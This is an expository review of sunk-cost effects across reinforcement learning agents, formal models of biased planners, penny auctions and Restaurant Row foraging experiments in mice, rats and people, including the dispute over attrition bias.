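Past spending can also be correlated with persistence even when the policy ignores past spending. In the project example, agents that have spent more tend to have fewer steps left, so they have more reason to finish. Across all agents, the heavy spenders would therefore quit less often. This correlation would disappear among agents with the same observation.

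In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the full state, so it may need memory to act well. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) cites a maze example of Michael Littman's to show that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. In 60 per cent of the problems tested in the same work, however, the best memoryless policy came within 20 per cent of the best policy with memory.

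Van Zuijlen and Antunes note that instead of keeping its whole history, an agent that needs memory can use its *belief state*, the probability of each possible hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that acts on accurate beliefs uses its past only as evidence, so two agents with the same belief state should make the same choice even if one has spent far more than the other.

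### Effort as evidence

If the project instead takes either two steps or eight, with equal probability, and only the payoff reveals which, the agent should start. Working for two steps and then quitting if the payoff has not come gives it an even chance of gaining 6 points or losing 4, an average of +1. If the payoff has not come after two steps, the agent knows that six steps remain, and it should quit. But if it carries on by mistake and has done four steps in total, only four remain, finishing is worth +2, and it should continue.

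So without discounting, the best choice changes from continuing to quitting and back to continuing as the agent spends more. Like the robot with the broken gauge, the agent has to count its steps to work out how many are left.

Past losses are often a reason to quit. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (2019) describes a model by Ryan and Lippman in which a firm runs a project of unknown profitability. The project either makes or loses money, each at a known average rate, but random fluctuations hide which. The best policy is to abandon the project when the probability that it is profitable falls below a threshold. If the two rates are equal in size, this probability depends only on the firm's starting estimate and its total profit so far, so the best policy is to quit once losses reach a fixed limit. Accumulated losses therefore make an agent that follows this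 policy more willing to quit, which is the reverse of the usual sunk-cost fallacy.

People respond to losses this way too. In a survey that Baliga and Ely cite, Garland, Sandefur and Rogers asked petroleum geologists whether to continue exploring after one to four dry wells. The more dry wells the company had drilled, the less willing the geologists were to go on. Each dry well cost money, but it was also evidence that there was no oil.

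In a model by McAfee and colleagues, failure so far can also be a good sign, because a large investment that has not yet completed a project suggests that the remaining cost is low. This result assumes that completion becomes more likely as the investment grows, which is true of waiting for a bus that comes every half hour but not of buying lottery tickets.

In Baliga and Ely's model, past spending is useful evidence only to an investor who has forgotten how much she expected a project to be worth. The investor expects the project to be worth X, pays c₁ to start it and later learns that finishing will cost a further c₂. If she remembers X, she should finish whenever c₂ is no greater than X, whatever c₁ was. If she has forgotten X, a high c₁ suggests that X was high. But a high c₁ can also be a sign of high running costs later, which would make the project worth less. Which effect is stronger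 depends on the kind of project.

Baliga and Ely tested this on people, using projects in which the two costs were unrelated. Participants who could see all the information when they made the second decision tended to quit after an expensive start, although the starting cost was irrelevant. When they had to rely on memory for the project's value, they were instead roughly 20 to 30 per cent more likely to finish after an expensive start than after a cheap one. A learning agent with a poor memory could come to behave the same way. That would be sensible in tasks where high spending is a sign of a good project, but would become the sunk-cost fallacy if the agent continued to do it in tasks where high spending is not.

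### Goals that depend on the total

Some designers want an agent to do something other than maximise its expected return. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of an agent that should collect exactly three apples. It should pick up another apple when it has two and stop when it has three. It can't tell which to do from the apples left in the room, so it has to keep track of how many it has already collected.

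A goal that sets a minimum score can make an agent chase its losses. Suppose an agent succeeds if it finishes above −1 point, and its exact score does not otherwise matter. It can stop now, or spend 2 points on a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of returning 10 points. The gamble loses 1 point on average. An agent on 0 should stop, because it has already succeeded. An agent on −6 should gamble, because it will certainly fail if it stops but has a 10 per cent chance of finishing on +2 if it gambles.

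Both agents face the same gamble, but only the one with the larger past loss takes it. That choice is correct because the past loss has changed how well each option serves the agent's goal, although the same behaviour in a casino would make us suspect the sunk-cost fallacy. The cancellation argument fails because the agent's goal is to pass a fixed mark, not to maximise a sum. Subtracting P from both sides is valid for comparing expected totals, but not for comparing the chances of passing that mark.

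Many goals that take account of risk also make past gains and losses relevant to the agent's next choice. For example, an agent may maximise *conditional value-at-risk*, the average return over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent. Whether an outcome falls into that group depends on the total for the episode, so the best action can depend on how much the agent has already gained or lost. The same is true if each extra unit of total reward is worth less to the agent than the one before.

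The standard remedy is to treat the running total as part of the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues call this total, rescaled to allow for discounting, the agent's *stock*. For many goals, the best choice then depends only on the ordinary state and the stock, so the agent can forget the rest of its history. But *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) notes that the calculations require much more computation with the extra dimension.

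Marthe and colleagues also worked out which goals an agent can pursue without keeping a running total. Without discounting, and leaving aside goals that jump abruptly as the distribution of returns changes, the only ones that ordinary Bellman methods can optimise exactly are the expected return and a family called *exponential utilities*:

U(G) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)].

A negative λ makes the agent cautious and a positive λ makes it seek risk. Past rewards drop out because the exponential of a sum is a product. If the agent has already received P, then exp(λ(P + G)) = exp(λP) × exp(λG), and taking the logarithm gives

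U(P + G) = P + U(G).

The past again adds the same constant to the value of every action. A cautious agent with λ = −0.1 would refuse an equal chance of gaining 10 points or losing 6. The gamble gains 2 points on average, but its value under the formula is −0.91. If the agent has already lost 6 points, gambling is worth −6.91 and stopping is worth −6, so it still refuses, by the same margin.

Discounting makes the agent's attitude to risk change over time. From the start of the episode, the total is P + γ^t G_t, and exp(λP) still factors out. But λ now multiplies γ^t G_t, so the agent behaves at step t as if its λ had shrunk to λγ^t. With γ = 0.9, the agent that refused the gamble at step 0 would value it at about +1.6 at step 20, and accept, regardless of what it had lost by then. But if it had lost reward at every step, an observer could easily conclude that the losses had made it reckless.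 *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a different formula that keeps the agent's attitude to risk constant.

Past spending also matters to an ordinary agent when its budget is limited. If the agent in the project example began with 12 points and has spent 6, it has enough left for only three of the four remaining steps, so it should quit. An agent at the same stage with a fresh budget should finish, because it has enough points for all four. A designer can also make past spending matter directly, as Kleinberg and colleagues do in a model that penalises the agent for quitting in proportion to what it has spent.

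### Discounting that is not exponential

The discount factor γ shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay, so an agent's plans stay consistent over time. If finishing a project is worth +0.41 to an agent with four steps left, then ten steps earlier those same four steps are worth 0.41 × γ^10, which is smaller but still positive. An agent that discounts in another way can reverse its decision about quitting without any new information.

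Suppose an agent divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + d. This is a form of *hyperbolic* discounting, in which the weight on a reward falls steeply at first and then levels off with distance. Consider the last three steps of the project, which bring −2, −2 and +8. Seen from ten steps away, they are worth −2/11 − 2/12 + 8/13, or about +0.27, so the agent plans to finish. When it reaches them, they are worth −2 − 2/2 + 8/3, or about −0.33, and it quits because the first cost is now immediate while the payoff is still two steps away.

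The same kind of discounting can make an agent persist. Suppose that leaving a project gives a reward of −2 at once, for the effort involved, and 3.5 one step later, while staying gives nothing. Leaving now is worth −2 + 3.5/2 = −0.25. Leaving at the next step is worth −2/2 + 3.5/3, or about +0.17. So at every step the agent prefers to leave at the next one, and it never leaves. A person who keeps meaning to cancel a gym membership may be in a similar position. Past spending doesn't cause the delay, since an agent that had just joined the project for free would put off leaving in the same way.

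## Mathematical models of agents that count sunk costs

An agent that maximises its return can ignore past losses because they are the same whether it continues or quits. Kleinberg and colleagues model sunk-cost bias with an agent that treats quitting as if it meant losing an extra λC, where C is the total the agent has spent so far and λ (lambda) is at least zero and sets the strength of the bias. If λ is 1/3, an agent that has spent 30 points treats quitting as if it meant losing another 10.

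The agent moves through a network of points whose links run one way and never loop back. At each point it can stop, or it can pay that point's cost and move on, and chance then decides which point comes next. If it reaches the target, it collects a reward R. Stopping brings nothing more, so an unbiased agent continues if its expected payoff from continuing, E, is at least zero. The biased agent continues if

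E ≥ −λC.

When λ is zero, the two rules are the same. Otherwise, the agent accepts worse prospects the more it has spent, which is a sunk-cost effect in the strict sense.

### A slot machine

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the model with a slot machine that pays $10 with probability 1/3. A round normally costs $4, but the casino charges $3 for the first. On average, the first round is worth 10/3 − 3, or about 33 cents, and the second is worth 10/3 − 4, a loss of about 67 cents. An unbiased agent plays once and leaves, whether or not it wins.

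An agent with λ = 1/3 that does not know about its bias plays the first round for the same reason as the unbiased agent. If it loses, it has spent $3, so it counts quitting as losing another $1. Playing again loses only 67 cents on average, so it plays again. The agent has a two in three chance of reaching the second round, and including that round changes its average result from a gain of 33 cents to a loss of 11 cents.

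The discount traps this agent. If the first round cost $4, the agent would never start, because it would have no sunk cost to set against the expected loss. If the casino kept offering rounds at $4 after the discounted one, the agent would play until it won, because the felt cost of quitting grows with each loss. On average, it would play three rounds and pay $11 for a $10 prize.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

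Kleinberg and colleagues call an agent *naive* if it is unaware of its bias. At every step, it expects to behave like an unbiased agent from the next step onward. It therefore thinks it can go one step further and then quit without regret.

This mistake can lead to very large losses. Suppose a naive agent with λ = 1/3 has spent 10 points and can now only follow a chain of steps that leads to no reward. The next step costs 3.33. The agent counts quitting now as a loss of 3.33, and it expects to lose the same amount if it takes the step and then quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the agent continues when tied, so it takes the step. It has now spent 13.33, so it will accept a cost of 4.44 for the next step. Its total spending grows by a third each time, and after ten steps it has spent about 178 points without any reward.

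The naive agent's loss can thus grow exponentially with the size of the network, but only if the cost of a step also keeps rising. The agent always plans to quit at the next step, like a person who keeps meaning to cancel a gym membership. But in the agent's case past spending causes the delay, since an agent that reached the chain having spent nothing would quit at once.

A *sophisticated* agent knows about its bias and correctly predicts what it will do later. This knowledge does not remove the bias, because λC is part of how the agent weighs its options, not a false belief that it could correct. But the agent can avoid situations where it expects the bias to lead to a loss. With the slot machine, it predicts that if it plays and loses, it will play again, and that the two rounds together lose 11 cents on average. The bias therefore makes it too cautious to start, and it misses the 33 cents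 that an unbiased agent would expect to make.

Planning is also much harder for a sophisticated agent. An unbiased agent can work backwards from the target and store one value for each point, and a naive agent can use the same values. A sophisticated agent's future choices at a point depend on how much it will have spent by then, and routes to the same point can differ in total cost. After 30 forks, each with a lower-cost branch and a higher-cost one, there can be more than a billion possible totals.

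Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the general planning problem is #P-hard, a level of difficulty associated with counting all the solutions to a hard puzzle. Their proof uses the knapsack problem of counting how many selections from n objects weigh no more than some limit B. They turn each object into a coin flip that costs the agent either the object's weight or nothing. After the flips, the agent continues at a loss if they have cost it more than B, and quits otherwise. Its expected payoff therefore depends on how many of the 2ⁿ selections stay within the limit, so anyone who could calculate the payoff could also count those selections. The problem becomes manageable if all costs are small whole numbers, because the agent can then treat past spending as part of the state and make a table with an entry for every point and every possible total cost so far.

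### How much a sophisticated agent can lose

Let V be the unbiased agent's expected payoff. A sophisticated agent can always refuse to start, so its expected payoff is at least zero, and it loses at most V compared with the unbiased agent.

The decision rule gives a second limit. Suppose the sophisticated agent followed the unbiased agent's plan until the point where that plan stops. From then on, its bias could reduce its payoff by at most λ times what it had already spent, on average. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the sophisticated agent does at least this well, so its loss is at most λF, where F is the average amount the unbiased agent spends on failed attempts, counting successful attempts as zero. V is at most R − F, so F is at most R − V.

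The loss is therefore no greater than V and no greater than λ(R − V). The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, which gives

loss ≤ λR / (1 + λ).

For λ = 1/3 and a $10 prize, the limit is $2.50, far above the 33 cents that the agent gives up by avoiding the slot machine. With λ = 1, the limit is half the prize.

Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that the true limit is lower when λ is between 0 and 1. They found a limit of λR/e, or about 37 per cent of the prize at λ = 1, for *fan graphs*, which represent projects in which each step may bring immediate success and the last step is certain to succeed. For networks of three points, the limit at λ = 1 is about 17 per cent. Whether fan graphs are the worst case is an open question.

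### When the bias helps

These losses depend on chance. An agent with no other bias that knew every cost in advance would start only projects worth finishing, so its reluctance to quit would do no harm. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) presents an earlier model without chance events, but the agent in it also has *present bias*. The agent multiplies the cost of the next step by a number b and leaves later costs unchanged. With b = 2, doing an unpleasant task today seems twice as bad as doing it tomorrow.

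In one example, the agent wants to take a yoga class that costs 10 in effort and has a benefit of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1, plus 2 for the class. A deluxe membership costs 4 and includes the class. An unbiased agent buys the basic membership and takes the class, for a net benefit of 6.

Suppose b = 2 and λ = 1/2. An agent that is naive about both biases buys the basic membership too. When it is time for the class, the remaining cost of 12 feels like 24, which is 5 more than the benefit, while quitting feels like losing only 0.5, so the agent skips the class and has wasted 1.

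An agent that is sophisticated about both biases foresees this and buys the deluxe membership. On the day of the class, the effort of 10 feels like 20, so going feels like a loss of 1. But wasting a membership that cost 4 feels like a loss of 2, so the agent goes, for a net gain of 5. Sunk-cost bias therefore leaves this agent 5 points better off, because if it had only present bias and knew about it, it would expect to skip the class with either membership and would buy neither.

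Sunk-cost bias can also do the opposite and keep an agent from starting a worthwhile task. In a second example, a student with present bias b = 2 must finish three projects in a four-week course. Doing one project in a week costs 4, doing two costs 10, and passing the course is worth 17.5. If the student has only present bias and is aware of it, they know they would drop out rather than do two projects in the last week. So they do one project in each of the last three weeks and come out 5.5 ahead. If they also have sunk-cost bias, with λ = 3/4, and are aware of both biases, they foresee that after the first project they would put off the other two until the last week and then do both. From the start, that plan seems to cost more than passing is worth, so they never take the course.

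Kleinberg and colleagues show that an agent aware of both its present bias and its sunk-cost bias falls short of an unbiased agent by at most (b − 1) times the cost of the cheapest route to the target. Finding its own best route is still NP-hard. Being unaware of sunk-cost bias is much more dangerous in this model than having it, because an agent that knows only about its present bias can run up exponentially large costs.

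*Sunk Cost Bias and Time Inconsistency* (2023) reports experimental evidence that people can benefit from the bias in this way, because sunk costs make them put in more effort. *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* (2019) offers a different theoretical explanation, in which a person with strong present bias spends heavily now to signal to their future self that success is likely. Like Baliga and Ely's model of the forgetful investor, this model explains why a sunk-cost effect might arise, whereas a model with a fixed λ assumes one.

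### Selling under a daily holding cost

*Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias* (Kawase and Nakayoshi, 2026) analyses a seller who receives one offer a day for T days and pays a holding cost c for each day of waiting, such as the cost of parking an unused car until it sells. The seller knows how likely each price is but not which offers will come, and must accept the last offer if they reject all the others. By day t, the seller has paid c(t − 1), and selling that day feels worse by λ times this amount.

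Kawase and Nakayoshi's three types of seller differ in how they expect their bias to change. The *optimistic* seller expects to be unbiased from tomorrow, like the agent that Kleinberg and colleagues call naive. Kawase and Nakayoshi instead use *naive* for a seller who expects today's penalty to stay the same forever. The *sophisticated* seller knows that the penalty will grow with each day of waiting.

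In the main example, there are 12 days, holding the car costs 1 a day, λ is 1, and every price between 0 and 8 is equally likely.

| Seller | Lowest acceptable offer, day 1 | Day 3 | Day 6 | Average profit | Largest possible loss from bias, any prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 4.00 | 6.00 | 8.98 | 3.12 | 55 |
| Naive | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 4.76 | 11 |

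The optimistic seller raises the asking price by about 1 a day to recover the parking fees. From day 6 the price is above 8, more than anyone will ever offer, so a seller who still has the car has to wait until day 12. This happens about a fifth of the time, and in those cases a seller with no deadline would pay for parking forever. A higher fee can help. If parking cost 4 a day, the optimistic seller would take the first offer and make 4 on average.

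The naive seller behaves exactly like an unbiased one. It subtracts the same penalty whether it sells today or later, so the penalty cancels, just as past rewards cancel for a standard reinforcement learning agent. The sophisticated seller expects each extra day to add λc to the penalty, which has the same effect as raising the daily cost from c to (1 + λ)c, so it accepts offers that are too low.

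The sophisticated seller therefore loses money because of the bias but shows no sunk-cost effect. Only the optimistic seller responds to past spending. The sophisticated seller's lowest acceptable offer depends on the penalty still to come, so it would be the same if the parking so far had been free.

The optimistic seller can lose at most λc(T − 1)(T − 2)/2. On day t, this seller will give up as much as λc(t − 1) by waiting, to avoid a penalty of that size, and the formula sums these amounts over every day before the last. The sophisticated seller can lose at most λc(T − 1), for example by selling on the first day when prices are about to rise steadily. Both limits are for the most damaging possible prices. In the example with random offers, the optimistic seller loses 1.88 and the sophisticated seller loses 0.24.

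### Measuring the strength of the bias

The models show how much an agent could lose because of a bias of a given strength, and they can also be used to estimate that strength, λ, from an agent's choices. In the slot machine example, a naive agent plays the second round if 3λ is at least 2/3, so λ must be at least 2/9 if it plays and lower if it leaves. Observing its choices after it has spent different amounts would narrow the range.

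*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2016) estimated a similar number from 166,000 online auctions. In a penny auction, each bid costs money that the bidder can't get back, usually 75 cents on the American site studied, and the last person to bid wins the right to buy the item, often at a very low price. In Augenblick's model, a bidder who has spent S on bids treats an item worth v as if it were worth v + θS, where θ (theta) corresponds to λ. Adding θS to the prize is equivalent to penalising quitting in the 2017 model, where an agent that keeps going is sure to reach the target. The two differ slightly in an auction, where a bidder may pay and still lose.

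Unbiased bidders should on average get back 75 cents for each 75-cent bid. In the later stages of the auctions Augenblick studied, bidders got back only 18 to 24 cents. They accepted worse returns as the auction went on, which enjoyment of gambling would not explain, because people who enjoy gambling would bid too much from the start. Augenblick roughly calculated that each dollar spent made bidders act as if the item were worth just over a dollar more. Because keen bidders might both spend more and stay longer, Augenblick also followed the same people across several auctions. They were less likely to leave when they had spent more, though this effect was close to zero among the most experienced bidders.

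The estimate assumes that bidders do not foresee their own bias. Sophisticated bidders, who do foresee it, would stay away unless the auction compensated them for overbidding later, and the site could not have made its large profits from them. An estimate of λ for an artificial agent would have the same problem. An agent that refuses to play the slot machine might be sophisticated and strongly biased, or it might have no sunk-cost bias and just dislike risk.

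The designers of these agents wrote λ into the decision rule and worked out the consequences, so none of the agents learned to count sunk costs. If a standard Q-learning agent were trained on the slot machine for long enough, its estimate for the second round would settle near −0.67 and its estimate for leaving would be 0, so it would leave. Another trained agent might still act as if it had a λ above zero, but this could only be found by observing its choices.

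## Foraging experiments on animals and people

Like reinforcement learning agents, rats and mice learn tasks from rewards, and an experimenter can judge only from their choices whether they count sunk costs. In *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task*, Wikenheiser and Redish (2012) had rats run around a circular track with three feeders. Each feeder gave food after a delay that was fixed for the session, and the rat could leave for the next feeder at any time. With each of the six sets of delays used, a rat would have got food fastest by waiting only at the feeder with the shortest delay. The rats nearly always waited at the feeder with the medium delay as well, and often at the one with the longest.

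If the rats were trying to get as much food as possible, they persisted too long. This resembles the overstaying that biologists see in patch-leaving tasks, in which an animal (or, in some later experiments, an artificial agent) decides when to leave a food source that is running out. Wikenheiser and Redish also ran a reinforcement learning model of their task with a range of discount rates, and no version behaved like the rats.

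The researchers concluded that sunk costs influenced the rats, partly because other explanations had failed. The sunk cost might have been the energy a rat had used to reach a feeder. However, the run between feeders was equally long in every session, while the rats' reluctance to skip a feeder varied, so energy can't be the whole explanation. To isolate a sunk-cost effect, an experimenter needs to compare animals that have already used different amounts of time or energy but face the same remaining wait.

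### Restaurant Row and Web-Surf

A. David Redish's laboratory at the University of Minnesota developed a task, Restaurant Row, that seems to allow this comparison. A mouse or rat goes round four feeding sites, or "restaurants", each serving a different flavour of food. When it arrives at one, the pitch of a tone indicates how long it would have to wait for food, a random time between 1 and 30 seconds. The animal has a limited time to earn its food, so waiting at one restaurant leaves less time for the others.

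In Web-Surf, the version for people, participants have 30 minutes to collect four-second video clips of kittens, dancing, landscapes and bike accidents. A download bar shows how long they must wait for each clip.

In the most informative version of these tasks, every trial has two stages. In the *offer zone*, the animal hears a tone that signals the delay before food, but the countdown does not start. It can skip the offer or accept it by moving into the *wait zone*, where the countdown runs and the tone falls in pitch as the remaining wait shrinks. The animal can still quit during the countdown, but it then loses the offer and has to move on. For people, the two zones are stages on a screen.

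Most animals and people behave as if they had a threshold waiting time for each flavour or type of video. A mouse with a threshold of 18 seconds for chocolate usually accepts shorter waits and skips longer ones, but it makes exceptions and sometimes quits an offer it has just accepted.

In *Sensitivity to "Sunk Costs" in Mice, Rats, and Humans* (2018), Sweis, Abram and colleagues used these exceptions to look for a sunk-cost effect. Suppose a mouse has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second offer it accepted, and on another trial has waited 15 seconds of a 25-second offer for the same food. It has 10 seconds left in both cases. A *matched-future comparison* tests how often decision-makers quit when they have the same prospects but different past investments. Sweis and colleagues recorded how often the animal or person stayed to the end for every combination of time spent and time left.

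In all three species, those who had already waited longer were more likely to finish the same remaining wait. Redish's group reanalysed the 2018 data four years later and found that time left, time spent and the interaction between the two accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the chance of finishing. The interaction matters because past waiting makes the most difference when a long wait remains, since nearly everyone stays when only a second or two is left.

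The effect appeared only in the wait zone. Time that animals and people spent deciding in the offer zone used up the same limited budget, but it did not make them more likely to keep waiting. Sweis and colleagues inferred that sunk costs begin to affect decisions once an animal has committed to an offer.

### Attrition bias

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, accept that the pattern exists but argue that it is not evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Animals that have waited 15 seconds have the same wait ahead as animals that have waited 5, but they are keener on the food on average, because more of the less keen ones have had time to leave. This is *attrition bias*, a false pattern that arises because the trials still running late differ from those that ended early. The name comes from medical research, where a treatment can look better than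 it is if patients who are doing badly drop out.

A hypothetical case shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that on half of its trials a mouse is determined to get the food and never quits. On the other half it is wavering, and has a 10 per cent chance of quitting in each second. In both states, the time already spent has no effect on its chance of quitting.

In 1,000 trials with a 10-second wait, the mouse would finish all 500 determined trials and about 174 of the 500 wavering ones, because its chance of finishing a wavering trial is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. At the start of a 10-second wait, its overall chance of finishing is therefore 67 per cent.

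If 1,000 trials have a 20-second wait, 674 are still running after 10 seconds. The mouse is determined in 500 of these and wavering in the other 174. It finishes all 500 of the first group and about 61 of the second. That is 561 of the 674, or 83 per cent, although the mouse again has 10 seconds left to wait.

| Seconds already waited | Share of remaining trials that are determined | Chance of finishing with 10 seconds to go |
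|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 89% | 93% |

The first and last columns alone would suggest that the mouse was counting its sunk costs. Computer programs can give the same impression, even memoryless policies that have no information about what they have spent. Pooling the records of two such policies, one that never quits and one that quits 10 per cent of the time, gives exactly the numbers in the table.

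Ott and colleagues built a more realistic model of the foraging task. Their simulated animal has a *willingness to wait*, W, which the model draws at random at the start of each trial from a bell curve with an average of 18 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The animal accepts the offer if W is greater than the delay. W then changes at random in each second of waiting, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, and the animal quits if W falls below the time left. The decision to quit doesn't depend on time already spent, so two simulated animals with the same W and the same time left make the same choice even if one has waited longer.

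This simulated animal accepts about 73 per cent of 15-second offers but only 8 per cent of 25-second offers, because it needs an unusually high W to accept the longer wait. On the trials it accepts, W starts at an average of about 20 seconds for the shorter offer and 27 for the longer one. Ignoring drift, W is therefore about 10 seconds above the quitting point when 10 seconds remain of the shorter wait, and about 17 seconds above it when 10 seconds remain of the longer one. The animal is more likely to finish the longer wait because W was higher when it accepted.

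Drift in W is a second source of attrition. If W falls, the animal tends to quit, so the trials that last are mostly ones in which W has held steady or risen. Ott and colleagues point out that this would produce the pattern even if every trial began with the same W. In their million simulated trials, as in the real data, most quitting happened early in the wait, and the apparent effect grew with time spent.

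Ott and colleagues call their simulated animal rational and compare it to an economist in a slow queue for coffee. The coffee is worth more to her if she slept badly, and she should leave if her meeting starts earlier than planned. She maximises her rewards at each moment, given what the coffee is worth to her then. A mouse whose willingness to wait changes for no good reason may well be making mistakes other than the sunk-cost mistake.

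The same problem affects other animal studies. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* (2020), Watzek and Brosnan trained monkeys to follow a moving target with a joystick for a reward. The best strategy was to track it for one second and give up if no reward came, but the monkeys often carried on to the end. Attrition can't explain this over-persistence. Watzek and Brosnan also found that monkeys were more likely to finish the longer they had already tracked the target, and Ott and colleagues suspect that attrition produced this second result. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* (2021) sorted trials in a similar way, by how many times a mouse had pressed a lever and how many presses remained, so its evidence for the sunk-cost fallacy has the same weakness.

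### Changing the offer during the wait

Ott and colleagues propose a better experiment, in which the experimenter replaces the time left with a new delay at a random moment during the wait. The new delay is chosen at random, independently of the original offer, and the animal has to decide whether it is worth waiting for. If animals that have waited longer before the change are more likely to accept a given new delay, this is better evidence that they count the time they have spent.

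Ott and colleagues tried the new test on two simulated animals. The first came from their original model, with a new W drawn at random when the offer changed, and its apparent sunk-cost effect disappeared. The second had a real sunk-cost effect, because its W rose by one second for every second it waited, and the test detected that effect.

Ott and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the new offer removes whatever made the animal keen on the old one. This may not be true of real animals. If the mouse in the simple example stays determined or wavering when the offer changes, the new test fails. The mouse is determined in 74 per cent of the trials that have lasted 10 seconds, so it will finish a new 10-second wait 83 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent at the start of a trial. An experimenter could avoid this by making it impossible to leave before the offer changes, so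 that no trials drop out. This is easy to do in a computer program by removing the exit action for a while.

They also suggest interrupting the animal at random times and offering it a smaller reward for giving up. Its choices would show how much it values the food at that moment, which the experimenter has to guess in the original task.

### The reply from Redish's group

Ott and colleagues released a first version of their argument in March 2021. In *Sunk cost sensitivity in mice, rats, and humans* (October 2021), Redish, Sweis and colleagues rejected the model because it did not match the results from several variants of the task. Redish, Abram and colleagues published the full reply a year later, in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (2022).

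The reply includes a new finding about when the effect occurs. For each moment of a wait, Redish and colleagues subtracted the time left from the animal's usual threshold. If a mouse with an 18-second threshold accepts a 25-second offer, the result starts at −7, so the mouse has made a bad choice by its own standards. Time already waited made staying more likely mainly while this number was negative, and the effect largely vanished once the time left fell below the threshold. This was true of mice, rats and two groups of people tested online, though the difference was not significant among the people in the 2018 study.

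Redish and colleagues think the animal is reconsidering a mistake. To correct it, the animal has to give up the time it has already spent, which gets harder the more it has spent. If this is right, the animal is committing the sunk-cost fallacy in the full sense, because it would usually do better to leave while the remaining wait is longer than its threshold.

However, this finding does not distinguish between the two explanations. When Redish and colleagues simulated the model of Ott and colleagues, they also found a larger effect for bad offers. This is because animals rarely quit good offers, so those trials have little attrition and leave little room for any effect.

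Redish and colleagues also argue that attrition does not produce the pattern in the model. They changed the simulated animal so that it accepted every offer, which reduced the differences in starting willingness between short and long waits, but the apparent sunk-cost effect was at least as strong as before. They then tried 36 combinations of settings and found no linear relationship between the size of the effect and the amount of attrition.

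But they measured attrition only in the starting value of W and did not count the second kind, in which trials drop out because W has drifted down. Ott and colleagues had already said that this second kind is enough on its own to produce the pattern, so they would expect the pattern to survive in these simulations.

Redish and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model's quitting rule. The quitting point falls by one second per second, so it moves away from W and the animal becomes less likely to quit as time passes. W can also drift upwards without limit. They regard both features as sensitivity to sunk costs, which the model was supposed to exclude.

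Whether the model shows a sunk-cost effect depends on the definition. Its quitting point is the time left until the food arrives, which falls as the food gets closer. Even an animal that ignores the past should take that into account, so the model has no sunk-cost effect under the strict definition, which requires the time already spent to affect the choice.

Redish and colleagues also tested a version in which the quitting point stayed at the original delay, and the pattern became weaker. But this version introduces the opposite of the usual sunk-cost effect, because the time an animal has spent makes it more ready to quit. Suppose W stays at 20 seconds and the offer is 15. In the original model, the animal will always wait up to 20 seconds more. With a fixed quitting point, it acts as if each second spent reduces its willingness to wait by a second, so after 10 seconds it will wait only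 10 more. This would be expected to hide some of the attrition.

The strongest evidence in the reply comes from individual animals. Some mice and rats show a large effect and others show none, and Redish and colleagues asked whether the model could reproduce these differences. They used how consistently each animal accepted short offers and skipped long ones to estimate how much its starting willingness varied, then compared its behaviour with that of simulated animals with the same variation. The model could match the size of the apparent sunk-cost effect in 208 mice only if its predictions were badly wrong about how steeply the chance of finishing falls as the wait gets longer for an animal that has just begun. Every group of mice and rats differed significantly from the model on at least one of these two measures.

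So this model does not describe the animals well. But Ott and colleagues had not claimed that it explained all of the animals' behavior, and their argument does not depend on its details. Attrition bias will arise in any task where willingness to wait differs between trials and the trials with less willingness end early. To show that a sunk-cost effect remains, an experimenter would have to measure or remove those differences. Redish and colleagues did not do this in their reply, and they did not run the experiment with changing offers.

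### Distraction and commitment

If animals and people count the time they have spent, they presumably have to notice it passing. Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish (2021) tested this almost by accident in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*. They ran Web-Surf online, and to keep people from wandering off during the waits, they added a yellow button to one version. The button darkened every 7 to 10 seconds, and people had to click it within 2 seconds.

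The researchers obtained usable data from 259 people on the original task and 280 on the version with the button, but left out 33 who preferred long waits to short ones. In the original version, people who had waited longer were again more likely to finish, especially when a long wait remained. In the version with the button, time already spent had no detectable effect on whether people finished.

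Kazinka and colleagues suggest that people who are busy with the button pay less attention to the delay and don't reconsider their choice. This would fit either a real sunk-cost effect or attrition. People quit 3.1 per cent of the waits they had begun in the original version but only 1.3 per cent with the button, so there was little attrition with the button. In the simple example, lowering the chance of quitting on a wavering trial from 10 to 4 per cent a second roughly halves the number of 10-second waits that the mouse abandons. It also shrinks the apparent sunk-cost effect from 16 percentage points to 3, which would be hard to detect in a small or noisy sample.

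The results are also probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest. Kazinka and colleagues grouped the data by time spent and time left and treated each group as a separate observation, but the groups are not independent because one person's 20-second wait contributes to many of them.

The offer zone is harder to interpret. Redish's group take the absence of an effect there as evidence that sunk costs affect choices only after a commitment. They find some further support in rats that had no separate offer zone. For these rats, the effect began only after the first few seconds, as if they were using that time to decide. Ott and colleagues reply that the two zones are too different to compare, because only time in the wait zone brings the food closer. Nobody knows why animals spend so much time in the offer zone, since an animal short of time should enter at once and decide while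 the countdown runs. Redish and colleagues suggest that animals hesitate outside because they find it hard to quit once they are in. This would make them a little like Kleinberg's sophisticated agent, which avoids situations where the bias would harm it.

Redish and colleagues also examined whether the first few seconds of indecision count as a sunk cost once the animal has decided to stay. The data suggested that they do for mice but not for rats. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the rat result depends on excluding one outlier, and even then the fitted curve explains only about 13 per cent of the variation.

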